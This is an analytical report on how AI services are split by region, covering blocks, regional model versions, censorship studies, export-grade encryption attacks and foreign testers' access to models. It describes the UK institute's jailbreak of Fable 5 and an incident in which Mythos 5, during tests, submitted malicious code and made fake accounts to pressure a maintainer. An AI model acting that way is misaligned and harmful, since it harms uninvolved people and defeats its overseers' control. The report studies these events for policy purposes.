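Country blocks work fairly well on companies that obey the law. A German carmaker's office in Shanghai won't buy Claude from a reseller on a messaging app, because it couldn't sign a proper contract, pass an audit or protect its designs. Some of its engineers may do so privately, but the carmaker can't build the model into its products or factory systems. Keeping out such companies may be the main effect of the blocks, and most of them are firms that no government considers dangerous.

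The delay from a block depends on who is trying to get in. Italian searches for VPNs had settled within a week. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A well-funded laboratory may therefore lose very little time, unless the developer withholds the model from public sale, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

The overall share of users that a block stops can be misleading. Suppose a block stops 95 per cent of a million barred users, but the 50,000 who get through include all 200 intelligence officers who tried. That result would satisfy a privacy regulator but would fail to achieve Lutnick's stated aim.

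Blocks make enforcement easier, too. Anthropic can close an account that a Chinese laboratory controls without proving distillation, because its terms exclude the laboratory. Governments can add penalties. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of those responsible for distillation campaigns and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Sanctions would seriously threaten Alibaba, which does business around the world, but would matter much less to a reseller in China with no assets or customers abroad, who could close one shop and open another.

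## How do regional versions of a model differ, and what did weaker export versions of software lead to?

Instead of blocking a model in a country, a company can sell a different version there. Some regional versions are the same model released later, and others share little more than a brand name.

| What differs | Example | What the versions share |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | Siri AI, missing from iPhones in the EU | The whole product, which already runs on European Macs |
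| Features | Meta's Llama 3.2, without image-reading models for EU developers | The text-only models |
| Filters | Grok's limits on pictures of real people | The weights |
| Weights | A ChatGPT retrained for the United Arab Emirates | The original model that OpenAI started from |
| The whole model | Apple's AI features in mainland China | The names of the features and the phone around them |

### Late releases and missing features

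In June 2026, Apple announced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, and said the same day that it would not be available on iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to let rival services work with their devices. The Act's duties cover the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad but not the Mac's, so people in the EU can use Siri AI on a Mac but not on an iPhone or iPad.

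According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), the European Commission rejected every solution the company proposed, including a plan to phase in access for rival assistants over 18 months through an intermediary program. MacRumors' *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe Is Apple's* (2026) reports the Commission's account that Apple simply asked for a blanket exemption, which the law doesn't offer. Both sides may be describing much the same request, because under Apple's plan Siri AI could have had abilities on the phone that its rivals lacked for up to 18 months.

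Apple's security worry is reasonable, since researchers have hijacked AI assistants to steal personal data. But Siri AI's absence in the EU is also useful to Apple. Aymeric (2026), in *Siri AI : votre iPhone en sera privé jusqu'au printemps 2027*, cites a Bloomberg report that the company knowingly used the absence to pressure Brussels, and expects no change before spring 2027.

Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, an open-weight model family from 2024, makes a similar distinction. It grants no rights in the image-reading models to people who live in the EU or companies based there. Meta had complained that European regulation was unpredictable. The clause doesn't apply to people who merely use a finished product, so a Spanish company may not build an app on these models, but people in Spain may use one built by an American company. Meta kept the clause for Llama 4 in 2025, and because every model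 in that family reads images, the restriction covers all of them. The files are the same everywhere, so only the fear of a lawsuit keeps a European developer from using a copy.

### Grok's filters

In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to digitally undress real women and children in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexual images of children. Several governments issued warnings or bans (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*).

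On 14 January X stopped the Grok account, which replies to users in public posts, from editing images of any real person to show them in revealing clothing, and applied this limit to all users. X also blocked users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to the statement DW quoted. The weights stayed the same, and X changed only what Grok would do for a user in a given place.

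The block did not fully work at first. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026), noted reports that people in the UK, France and Belgium could still make pictures of real people in swimwear the next morning, hours after the announcement. Later tests are more damaging. CBS News got such images of a consenting reporter from both the tool on X and the separate Grok app. In Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tried a series of prompts, and Grok sometimes complied even after they told it that the subject had not agreed.

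Even a perfect block of this kind could fail to protect the woman in the photograph, because X checks where the user is and she may live somewhere else. A user in a country without such a law could still make a fake undressed image of a woman in Manchester, and her neighbours might see it. Applying the strictest rule everywhere, as X did for edits through the Grok account, would avoid this problem.

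Regulators are still investigating X. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January into Grok's use within X. It left out the separate Grok app because the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, covers only certain designated services. Vergnolle wrote in early December as though a decision was still to come, and found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. In Britain, Ofcom opened a case on 12 January, which its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists as still open. Ofcom narrowed the case in October to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology policy.

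### Retrained weights

A company can also change the model itself by training it further. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reported on a plan to make a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates with the Emirati technology group G42. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market*, OpenAI was retraining an existing model to use the local Arabic dialect and respect Emirati law. One person involved said a key goal was for the chatbot to "project a political line consistent with the monarchy’s".

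OpenAI planned to keep the ordinary ChatGPT available in the Emirates too, and to tell users when local law prevented an answer. The notice matters because users who see it know to look elsewhere. Users of a retrained model get no such warning unless the developer adds one, and a model that has learned to present one side of a subject may do so fluently and confidently.

OpenAI is piloting a milder regional version in Estonia, a ChatGPT for students that includes local curricula, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to localization*. The company published its principles for such versions on 6 February 2026.

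Other companies can retrain a model if its weights are public. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, avoided or sanitised subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese government. Perplexity, an American AI search company, soon trained it to answer questions on those subjects and published the result as R1 1776. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes a test of the retrained model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, with people and AI models judging whether the answers were evasive. No state required this version, and anyone in any country who finds the files can choose between it and DeepSeek's.

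### A different company's model

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, launched in the United States in October 2024 but reached mainland China much later. According to BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model*, Bloomberg reported in 2025 that China required Apple to use local models, but only on devices bought in China. If that still holds, the restriction depends on where a phone was sold, and a phone bought in Paris keeps the same features in Shanghai.

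China's internet regulator registered Apple Intelligence in July 2026. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Cleared to Launch in China* (2026) reported that the service would use models from Alibaba and Baidu. A test version for developers followed on 4 November, with a public release planned for December. TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026) lists Siri, the writing tools and image recognition as the features that use Qwen, Alibaba's model. Hüber points out in *Qwen-Chatbot*, however, that nobody has confirmed which features rely on Qwen, and that Apple had reportedly trained its own model for China as well. The new Siri AI is missing in China too.

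iPhone owners in Chengdu and Chicago may press the same button and get text from two unrelated models, so testing one model would reveal almost nothing about the other.

### Comparing the versions

Differences in answers are harder to notice than missing features, and researchers look for these differences by asking one model the same questions in different settings.

A model's answers can differ greatly from one host to another. *R1dacted* (2025) compared Chinese open-weight models run on the researchers' own computers with the same models in their makers' web chats, which refused many prompts that the local copies answered. The gap was especially wide for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which censored very little when run locally. The web hosts evidently change something, but outsiders can't see whether they use a filter, a hidden instruction or a slightly different copy of the model.

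Error messages help to show whether a refusal comes from a separate filter or from the model's training. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers sent R1 646 politically sensitive prompts, nearly all in Chinese, and 20 harmless ones for comparison through DeepSeek's API. In some cases the API returned only the error "Content Exists Risk", which points to a filter outside the model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) records similar errors from Alibaba's Qwen3 Max on questions about Taiwan. R1 also writes refusals itself, and models distilled from it have learned to do the same, which points to training. But the 2026 study reached every model through cloud services, so it couldn't fully separate the effects of filtering and training.

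Hosts often save memory by storing each weight with fewer digits, and this can change which topics a model refuses to discuss. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) compared an 8-bit and a 16-bit copy of a smaller, 70-billion-weight version of Perplexity's R1 1776. The 8-bit copy refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, and the 16-bit copy refused none of them. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit copy replied that it couldn't answer. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's API ran the 8-bit copy. Customers were therefore using a version in which some of the censorship had returned, although Perplexity had checked the 16-bit copy during development. Both copies had the same retraining and were tested in the same language, so neither factor explains the difference. This is only one model, and others may be less affected by compression.

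A model can also refuse more often in one language than in another. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) measured how often models refused questions about political figures. YandexGPT and GigaChat, two Russian models, refused most often in Russian, which suggests their makers had a domestic audience in mind. The study found no clear pattern of this kind in other developers' models. It also couldn't always tell censorship from ignorance, since a model sometimes declines because it doesn't know the person.

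Some regional differences are unintended. Chatbots often receive the user's location in hidden text so that they can, for example, suggest a nearby restaurant. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) added locations in this way to creative writing prompts and open questions that had nothing to do with place, and counted how many answers mentioned one anyway. The share rose from 0.04 to 31.7 per cent for the small model Llama 3.1-8B. With a location, it was 21.3 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 8.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Replacing the location with the word "Unknown" still raised the rate, so the mere presence of a user profile has an effect. This is harmless in a short story, but the same thing could happen in legal or medical advice, and the user can't see the hidden text.

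*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) tested whether four American and three Chinese models assume a particular country's institutions when the language changes. Its conclusions cover only the services as users encounter them, since a provider may add hidden instructions. Even an API and a chat website can behave differently, and *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns against using test scores from one to judge the other.

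None of these studies compares two official regional editions of one closed frontier model, which is the comparison a regulator would most want. A developer could easily make this comparison, though each extra version needs its own tests.

### The international edition

In the 1990s, US law treated strong encryption as a munition, so American companies sold deliberately weaker versions of their software abroad. A company could freely export a web browser only if its encryption used short keys. A key is a secret number, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys an attacker has to try. The American edition of Netscape Navigator, then the leading browser, used 128-bit keys. The international edition used keys with 40 secret bits, which gives about 1.1 trillion possibilities.

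That was too few even in 1995, when Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message from the international edition in eight days with about 120 workstations and two larger machines.

The weak edition also spread within the United States. Americans had to declare that they were entitled to the strong one, and many didn't bother. In 1996 the US National Research Council concluded that the export limits had reduced the domestic supply of strong encryption, partly because companies preferred to make one product. Bradford gives a similar explanation for why firms follow strict European rules everywhere, but in this case the weaker standard spread.

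From 1997 the US government let approved banks obtain a certificate that switched a customer's export browser to strong encryption. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export ordinary retail encryption of any strength after a one-time review, and the weak editions soon disappeared from the shops. Commerce took an approach similar to the bank exemption in June 2026, when it restored Mythos 5 to listed organisations before anyone else.

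The weak methods remained in other software. Browsers and servers agree on an encryption method at the start of each connection, and the designers of the shared protocol had included "export" methods so that an American server could connect to a foreign browser. Server software kept them for old customers. Modern browsers never requested them, so few administrators saw a reason to turn them off.

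### How attackers could force the weak mode

In March 2015, researchers from the French institute Inria, Microsoft and the Spanish institute IMDEA published an attack called FREAK. It works only if the attacker controls part of the network between the user and the website, such as the wifi in a café.

1. The browser contacts a bank's server and lists the strong methods it accepts.
2. The attacker changes the list so that it asks for an export method.
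3. The server still supports that method, so it sends a weak 512-bit key and signs it as genuine.
4. The browser ought to reject a weak key that it never requested. Because of a bug, Safari, Android's browser and several others accepted it.
5. The attacker works out the secret behind the weak key, reads the connection and forges the final check that should have exposed the change.

In 1999, a team with about 300 computers needed several months to break one 512-bit RSA key. By 2015, it took around seven and a half hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers also reused one weak key until they restarted, so an attacker could pay once to break it and then read many connections.

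Logjam, which followed in May, exploits the export version of another method, Diffie-Hellman, in which both sides build a shared secret from a public prime number. It works without a bug in the browser. The server signs the prime but not the name of the method, so the browser can't detect that the attacker has changed the request. The prime it receives is small, but browsers at the time accepted primes of that size.

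Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, who described Logjam in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, found that 82 per cent of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of calculation on that prime, they could break a connection that used it in about a minute. This let them break connections to 7 per cent of the million most popular websites that offered encrypted connections.

| Attack | Made public | Popular encrypted sites at risk (top million) | All servers with certificates that browsers trust |
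|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | March 2015 | 9.6% | 36.7% |
| Logjam | May 2015 | 8.4% | 3.4% |

The FREAK figures come from internet scans by a University of Michigan team, and the Logjam figures come from the researchers who discovered that attack. Both are measures of how many servers still accepted the weak mode. A FREAK attack also worked only if the victim's browser had the bug, so fewer than 36.7 per cent of people were at risk.

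A third attack, DROWN, followed in March 2016 and put about a third of all encrypted web servers at risk. It relied on a protocol from the 1990s and took the least computation against that protocol's export methods. Many of these web servers had disabled the old protocol but shared a key with another machine, often a mail server, that still allowed it.

Researchers found all three attacks, and nobody has publicly tied any of them to a real theft. But the victims would have included Americans with up-to-date computers, fifteen years after the export rule ended. The NSA's public website accepted the weak keys that FREAK exploited.

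### Does the comparison hold for AI?

The main difference between a hosted model and an export browser is that one company runs the hosted model. Export browsers and the servers they connected to belonged to millions of owners, and no one could update them all. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from every user in a few hours. Companies do keep old models running for a while, because business customers build products on them and dislike sudden changes. But the company decides when to retire a model, so a weak regional version of a hosted model shouldn't stay in use for fifteen years through neglect.

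Open-weight models are much more like the old browsers. DeepSeek can't recall R1, and Perplexity can't recall the compressed copies of R1 1776, so a flaw in any of them will last as long as people keep using the files.

Encryption with a 40-bit key failed to protect the person who used it, whereas most regional AI versions are less capable or more restricted than the original. A missing Siri feature, for example, doesn't help an attacker. Weak encryption is more comparable to an AI version with weaker safeguards, such as Grok in places where using AI to undress people in pictures is legal. Anyone can probably reach that version with a VPN, and it harms people other than the user.

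An attack like FREAK, which forces the weak mode on someone who never chose it, would be harder with a hosted model but not impossible. If a developer set its filters by country and relied on the app to report the country, someone who tampered with the app's requests could switch other people's sessions to the loosest rules. There is no well-known case of this. TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of the web's encryption protocol, prevents attacks like FREAK because it removed the export methods and requires the server to sign the whole opening exchange. An AI developer could similarly work out the user's region on its own servers and keep the most important safeguards identical in every version.

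DROWN shows the risk of versions that share a secret. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, so a jailbreak of the public product can expose the abilities of the restricted one. Regional editions that only put different filters around the same weights have the same problem, and all of them are only as protected as the one with the weakest filter. Retraining the weights for each region would reduce the risk if it removed the restricted abilities, but the developer would have to pay for it with every new model.

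## Can safety testers and regulators still examine a model that is closed to their country?

Foreign safety testers can examine a closed model only if its developer agrees to share it and the developer's government doesn't object. The US government objected twice in 2026. Its June order covered foreign governments as well as customers, and in September it asked American developers to keep new models from British testers until US agencies had finished their own tests. Most of the evidence concerns the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested leading models since 2023, often before their release.

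### What an outside examiner needs

Anyone with an account can look for holes in a model's safeguards, but a thorough examination takes more.

- Examiners need time with the model before release, because attackers can already use any flaw that turns up after the launch. A rushed test can also make a model look safer than it is. AISI found that AI agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power.
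- They need a version with fewer safeguards. Fable 5 hands blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so a tester who asks it for an attack may end up measuring Opus. Only something like Mythos 5 shows what the underlying model can do.
- They need usage records, which show how people misuse the model in practice. The developer or its cloud host holds these.
- They need incident reports, because a fault that appears in one country may exist everywhere.
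- They need a legal right to ask, or a developer can refuse all of this.

| Need | US government | UK's AISI | EU's AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access before release | By agreement with developers | By agreement, if Washington doesn't object | No clear right |
| Version with fewer safeguards | By agreement | By agreement | Can evaluate models on the EU market |
| Usage records | Anthropic has promised early reports on misuse | Whatever developers choose to share | Can demand documents |
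| Incident reports | Developers must report security incidents | Whatever developers choose to share | Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents |
| Legal right to ask | Weak for testing, though Commerce has used export licences as pressure | None | Yes, for models on the EU market |

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI depends on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. President Trump's AI task force announced the American duty to report incidents only on 9 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Anthropic has also promised to show US officials its reports on attackers before it publishes them. Other governments will presumably have to wait for publication.

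Britain is trying to get some of this information from companies it can reach. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the government plans stricter rules for how companies that run critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches. A power company can report an attack, but it will rarely know which model the attacker used.

### The UK institute's tests of Fable 5

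AISI had access to Fable 5 before its public launch on 9 June. That day, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, wrote on X that it had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Within a few hours, the red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, had a jailbreak that drew malicious answers to single questions. After two more days of work, the jailbreak sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task that involved using software tools.

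The later result is more serious, even with the "sometimes", because a model that carries out the steps itself does much of the attacker's work. It was arguably worse for Anthropic than Amazon's finding, because AISI was working towards a universal technique while Amazon's researchers had a narrow one. Some early coverage guessed that the British result had prompted the order, but Anthropic later attributed the order to Amazon's report.

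Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, which is consistent with AISI having made progress towards one. It added that researchers at CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, had tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

AISI and CAISI can both be right. In December 2025 AISI reported that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models (Computer Weekly). Fable 5's safeguards may have been stronger than other models' and still breakable. A foreign regulator who heard only CAISI's verdict, as Anthropic relayed it, would have formed a more favorable view of them.

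### Who lost access in June

The order made no exception for safety work. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it barred foreign governments, companies and individuals. Downing Street spent the weekend asking the White House to restore British access. A source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

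AISI's own test access very probably stopped, since AISI belongs to a foreign government whose request for an exemption had failed. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) also lists foreign safety institutes among those affected by the American restrictions.

The interruption lasted less than three weeks for Fable 5. It may have lasted longer for Mythos 5, because the first exemptions, on 26 June, went to American organisations and Anthropic was still negotiating over its foreign partners on 30 June. AISI was testing Mythos 5 at some point in July, so any gap for that model lasted between 18 days and about seven weeks.

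Anthropic's foreign employees were also barred. Lutnick's letter of 26 June let them use Mythos 5 again but, as Mayer Brown notes, did not address exemptions for Fable 5. For the next four days, a Canadian safety researcher at Anthropic on a work visa could lawfully use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, which has more safeguards.

### Did the order shut out the people needed for the fix?

Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights might bar some of the researchers needed for a fix. The same concern applies to the June order, which covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick later exempted these employees, which suggests that Commerce came to see the problem.

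Anthropic had a new classifier ready within 18 days despite the order. This was probably the easiest kind of repair to make under such a rule, because engineers can do much of the work on a classifier without running Fable 5, particularly with Amazon's report in front of them. A fault in the model's own behaviour would be harder to repair, because researchers have to run the model many times to study it. Outsiders can't tell how much the rule delayed the repair without knowing how many of Anthropic's safety researchers were foreign nationals.

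The rule probably did more harm to testing of the repaired safeguards. ClearanceJobs (2026) reported that Anthropic had named Britain's AISI among the testers of the original safeguards, but Anthropic named only CAISI when it described tests of the new ones. If AISI had no access until July, Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale without a check by the team that had just reported substantial progress towards breaking it.

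### The September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI took no part in pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. At about the same time, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Politico reported a likely explanation on 24 September. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior official said that the United States wanted to make its own systems secure first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".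 The British test of GPT-6 Astra is consistent with that policy only if American agencies had already finished testing the model.

The White House had asked for a delay rather than a permanent ban, but a delay can still leave a tester no time to examine a model before release. If the American tests end the day before the launch, AISI starts testing the model at the same time as customers start using it.

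On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. Butcher credits lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, counting from Politico's report, but by 11 October Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days. They conclude that AISI can no longer take early access for granted. This is hard to dispute, since a request with no legal force was enough to interrupt that access.

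### CAISI's part in release decisions

CAISI also tests models by agreement with their developers and does not license them. Its influence comes from what other officials decide after its tests. Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5 after CAISI had tested the new safeguards, and OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general sale after a further round of CAISI tests. A developer that wants to avoid a letter like the one Anthropic received therefore has a much stronger reason to satisfy CAISI than AISI.

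Foreign governments can see little of how US reviews of frontier models work, because the White House has not published its testing framework. In September, British observers feared that only Washington would review these models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

In April 2024, CAISI and AISI, then both called AI safety institutes, formally agreed to test models together and to share research findings, access to models and expert staff. Late that year they published joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. The next joint test with CAISI on AISI's blog is a July 2026 test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The two institutes found that it trails the leading closed American models in hacking ability.

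So their published cooperation has moved from unreleased American models to a Chinese competitor's. They may share more in private, but in 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold models from AISI despite the 2024 agreement on access.

### Joint tests by the international network

The wider group of national institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has worked mainly on how to test models, and less on judging particular ones. In a joint exercise published in July 2025, members tried out methods for testing AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The network discussed what its members agree on and which questions remain open in the run-up to India's AI summit in early 2026, and again in Seoul that July.

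Membership doesn't entitle an institute to access any developer's model. But shared testing methods make it easier for institutes to rely on each other's results, and several national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. If only CAISI can access a model, the others could at least understand how it got its results, provided it publishes them.

Open-weight models avoid this problem because any institute can download and run them. AISI tested two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. An institute without access to the best American models can therefore roughly estimate their abilities about half a year late, but it learns nothing about their safeguards. If Beijing stopped its developers from publishing their best weights,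 as officials have discussed, foreign testers would lose this way of estimating abilities too.

### What European authorities can demand

The EU's AI Office can demand almost nothing about a model that is not offered in the EU, because the AI Act's duties for model developers begin only when a model reaches the EU market. The office would have no right to test such a model even if criminals on another continent used it to attack a hospital in Lyon.

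Mythos 5 is a less clear case because Europeans can buy Fable 5, which is the same model with more safeguards. The AI Office could argue that Anthropic has already placed the underlying model on the EU market, and ask to evaluate it without the filters. Anthropic could reply that Mythos 5 is a separate product with its own short list of customers. The AI Office seems to have the better argument, since these duties apply to the model, not the filters around it, but the point is untested.

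A legal right to examine the models would not have helped in June, because the Commission's enforcement powers began only in August and Anthropic would have needed an American licence to show either model to a Commission official.

Europeans have instead obtained Mythos by negotiation. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the EU access in early June, after weeks of talks, and that the EU lost it days later because of the order. In September Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Mythos 5.1 was already out. ENISA's access also helps Europe's cyber defenders more directly than it helps the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act.

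There is less evidence about banks and infrastructure operators. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic planned to give British financial institutions access, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing had foreign members before the June order. Tom Tugendhat, a British MP, complained in June that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, but he may have meant access to Fable 5, which anyone could buy. It is unclear how many European banks have ever used a Mythos model. Those that did could look for security holes in their own systems, which is different from examining the model.

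### The case for keeping testers out

An administration official told Axios in June that the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. A government can reasonably repair its networks before it lets others use a tool for breaking into them. Anyone who knows how to get past Fable 5's safeguards may also gain some of Mythos 5's hacking ability, and each extra team that looks for a way past them could leak what it finds.

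Tests by foreign agencies can also go wrong. In July 2026, models in AISI's cybersecurity tests acted against uninvolved people. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real harm, but calls it a serious incident. A critic in Washington could fairly object that a foreign agency had lost control of an American model that had few safeguards.

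But American companies had the same trouble. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in early August that OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently disclosed that their models hacked real organisations during routine tests. This looks like a problem with how everyone ran tests, whatever their nationality. AISI responded by tightening its agents' internet access and adding monitoring that should block malicious agents as they act.

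The incident also gave Anthropic useful information. AISI published a report and later a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, and Anthropic did its own analysis. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempts similar attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. If AISI had had no access to either model, someone else might have found these faults, but customers might have found them first.

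Keeping AISI out does little to reduce the number of people who could misuse a model. More than 100 American organisations and their foreign staff could use Mythos 5 after 26 June, and one vetted government institute would add few people. Theft is a more serious worry, but a tester that only sends requests to a model never holds the weights, so a thief would do better to attack the developer. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models, Butcher reports.

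The need to keep weaknesses secret is a better reason for caution, and it justifies limits on what testers publish. The passages SiliconANGLE quoted from Davies's post about Fable 5 disclosed that a jailbreak existed and how long it had taken, but not how it worked. Washington could make withholding the method a condition of access for allied institutes, vet the staff involved, and insist on a few days' head start for its own agencies. It would still get a second opinion from people who are good at breaking safeguards.

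At the G7 summit in June, governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the strongest models. Chatham House expects this talk to increase fears of a gap between countries inside the scheme and those outside it. Britain would have a good chance of joining, but a Kenyan regulator would probably still depend on whatever the British and American governments chose to publish.

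## Does splitting AI services by region make them safer overall?

A company splits an AI service by region when it blocks some places or people, or sells them a different version. Splitting can contain the damage from a mistake, but it does little to stop skilled attackers and gives testers more work. The overall effect is hard to measure because there is no record of the harm that blocking prevents.

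### What splitting can do for safety

A dangerous ability should do less harm if fewer people have it. Someone who wanted to try hacking with Fable 5 out of curiosity may give up when the service refuses the connection. However, the most determined users, who can do the most damage, may get through anyway. The value of a block also depends on what else is available. Other models, including a Chinese one, found the flaws described in Amazon's report, so blocking Fable 5 alone did little to limit access to that ability. A block achieves more when one model is far ahead of the rest, as officials believed Mythos was.

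A block can also give defenders time. If a model can find flaws in the software that runs power stations, delaying its release abroad lets the owners repair them first. AISI's tests suggest that open-weight models catch up within months, so the head start is short but useful. But region is a poor way to choose defenders. A programmer in Prague may maintain free software that American power companies use. In an open letter about the June order, more than 170 tech executives complained that it had deprived defenders of their strongest tools while China's abilities advanced, DW reported. A delay that exempted defenders of every nationality would address this complaint, but it would require a list of vetted customers rather than a regional split.

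States can also enforce their own laws if services differ by country. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe four stable outcomes when national rules compete. Separate local rules can coexist, governments can agree on a common standard, companies can adopt one state's standard everywhere, or each state can insist on its own rules regardless of the consequences. They call coexisting local rules the good version of a multipolar world, as long as companies can adapt their products cheaply. Consumer protection already works this way, since companies sell many of the same goods in Europe and the United States with different warranties.

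South Korea's duty to label AI-generated content fits that description well. Grok's regional filter doesn't, because the fake images can harm people in other countries. A local law may also have nothing to do with safety. One aim of the Emirati version of ChatGPT was to support the monarchy's political line.

Countries with different rules can learn from each other. Economists could study how ChatGPT affected programmers in 2023 because Italy banned it while Austria and France didn't. If Spain required a filter on medical advice and Portugal did not, health researchers could look for a difference in the number of people who took the wrong dose of a drug. They would need usage figures from the developer, and the result could mislead them if many Spaniards used a VPN to avoid the filter. This method suits common harms but would be useless for a rare disaster, such as an attack on a power grid,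 because researchers would have too few cases to compare.

The best argument for splitting is that it limits how far mistakes spread. A developer that releases an update in one region first may find a fault before it reaches everyone else. Splitting also limits the reach of a bad rule, as when Italy's ban left ChatGPT running in France. If Anthropic had been able to tell foreigners from Americans in June 2026, Americans would have kept access to Fable 5.

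But a rule that hurts only foreigners is easier for a government to keep. Britain asked for an exemption from the June order and Washington refused. American customers and executives, who had also lost the models, had more influence. If Anthropic had been able to cut off only foreigners, there would have been less domestic pressure, and the order might have lasted longer than eighteen days for them.

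### The cost of testing each version

Suppose a developer sells six regional versions of a model, updates each one three times a year and spends 2,000 hours testing each update. Testing then takes 6 × 3 × 2,000 = 36,000 hours a year, compared with 6,000 for a single version.

In practice, some of the testing on one version also counts for the others. If 80 per cent carries over, the developer spends 2,000 hours testing one version in full and 400 hours on each of the other five. Each round of updates then takes 4,000 hours, and the year's total is 12,000.

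| Share of a test that carries over | Hours a year for six versions | Compared with one version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36,000 | 6 times |
| 50% | 21,000 | 3.5 times |
| 80% | 12,000 | 2 times |
| 95% | 7,500 | 1.25 times |

Nearly everything testers learn about one regional version applies to another if the two differ only in their release dates. If the versions have the same weights but different filters, testers can reuse what they learned about the model's abilities, but they have to attack each filter separately. Almost nothing carries over between two unrelated models, such as those behind Apple's American and Chinese AI features.

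Developers can easily overestimate how well the results of checking one copy of a model apply to another, as Perplexity did when it checked a different copy of R1 1776 from the one its customers used.

A full-time tester works about 1,800 hours a year, so the extra 6,000 hours in the 80 per cent case amount to three or four people, which any frontier developer can afford. But a public institute with a fixed staff and 6,000 hours a year for this developer can cover all six versions only by halving the depth of its tests, even if 80 per cent of each test carries over.

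Splitting AI services by region sometimes saves work for a regulator. Meta's licence keeps the image-reading Llama models from European developers, so a European authority has less reason to test those developers' products for attacks hidden in images. But Meta saves no work, because it still has to test the full models for everyone else.

### Other costs

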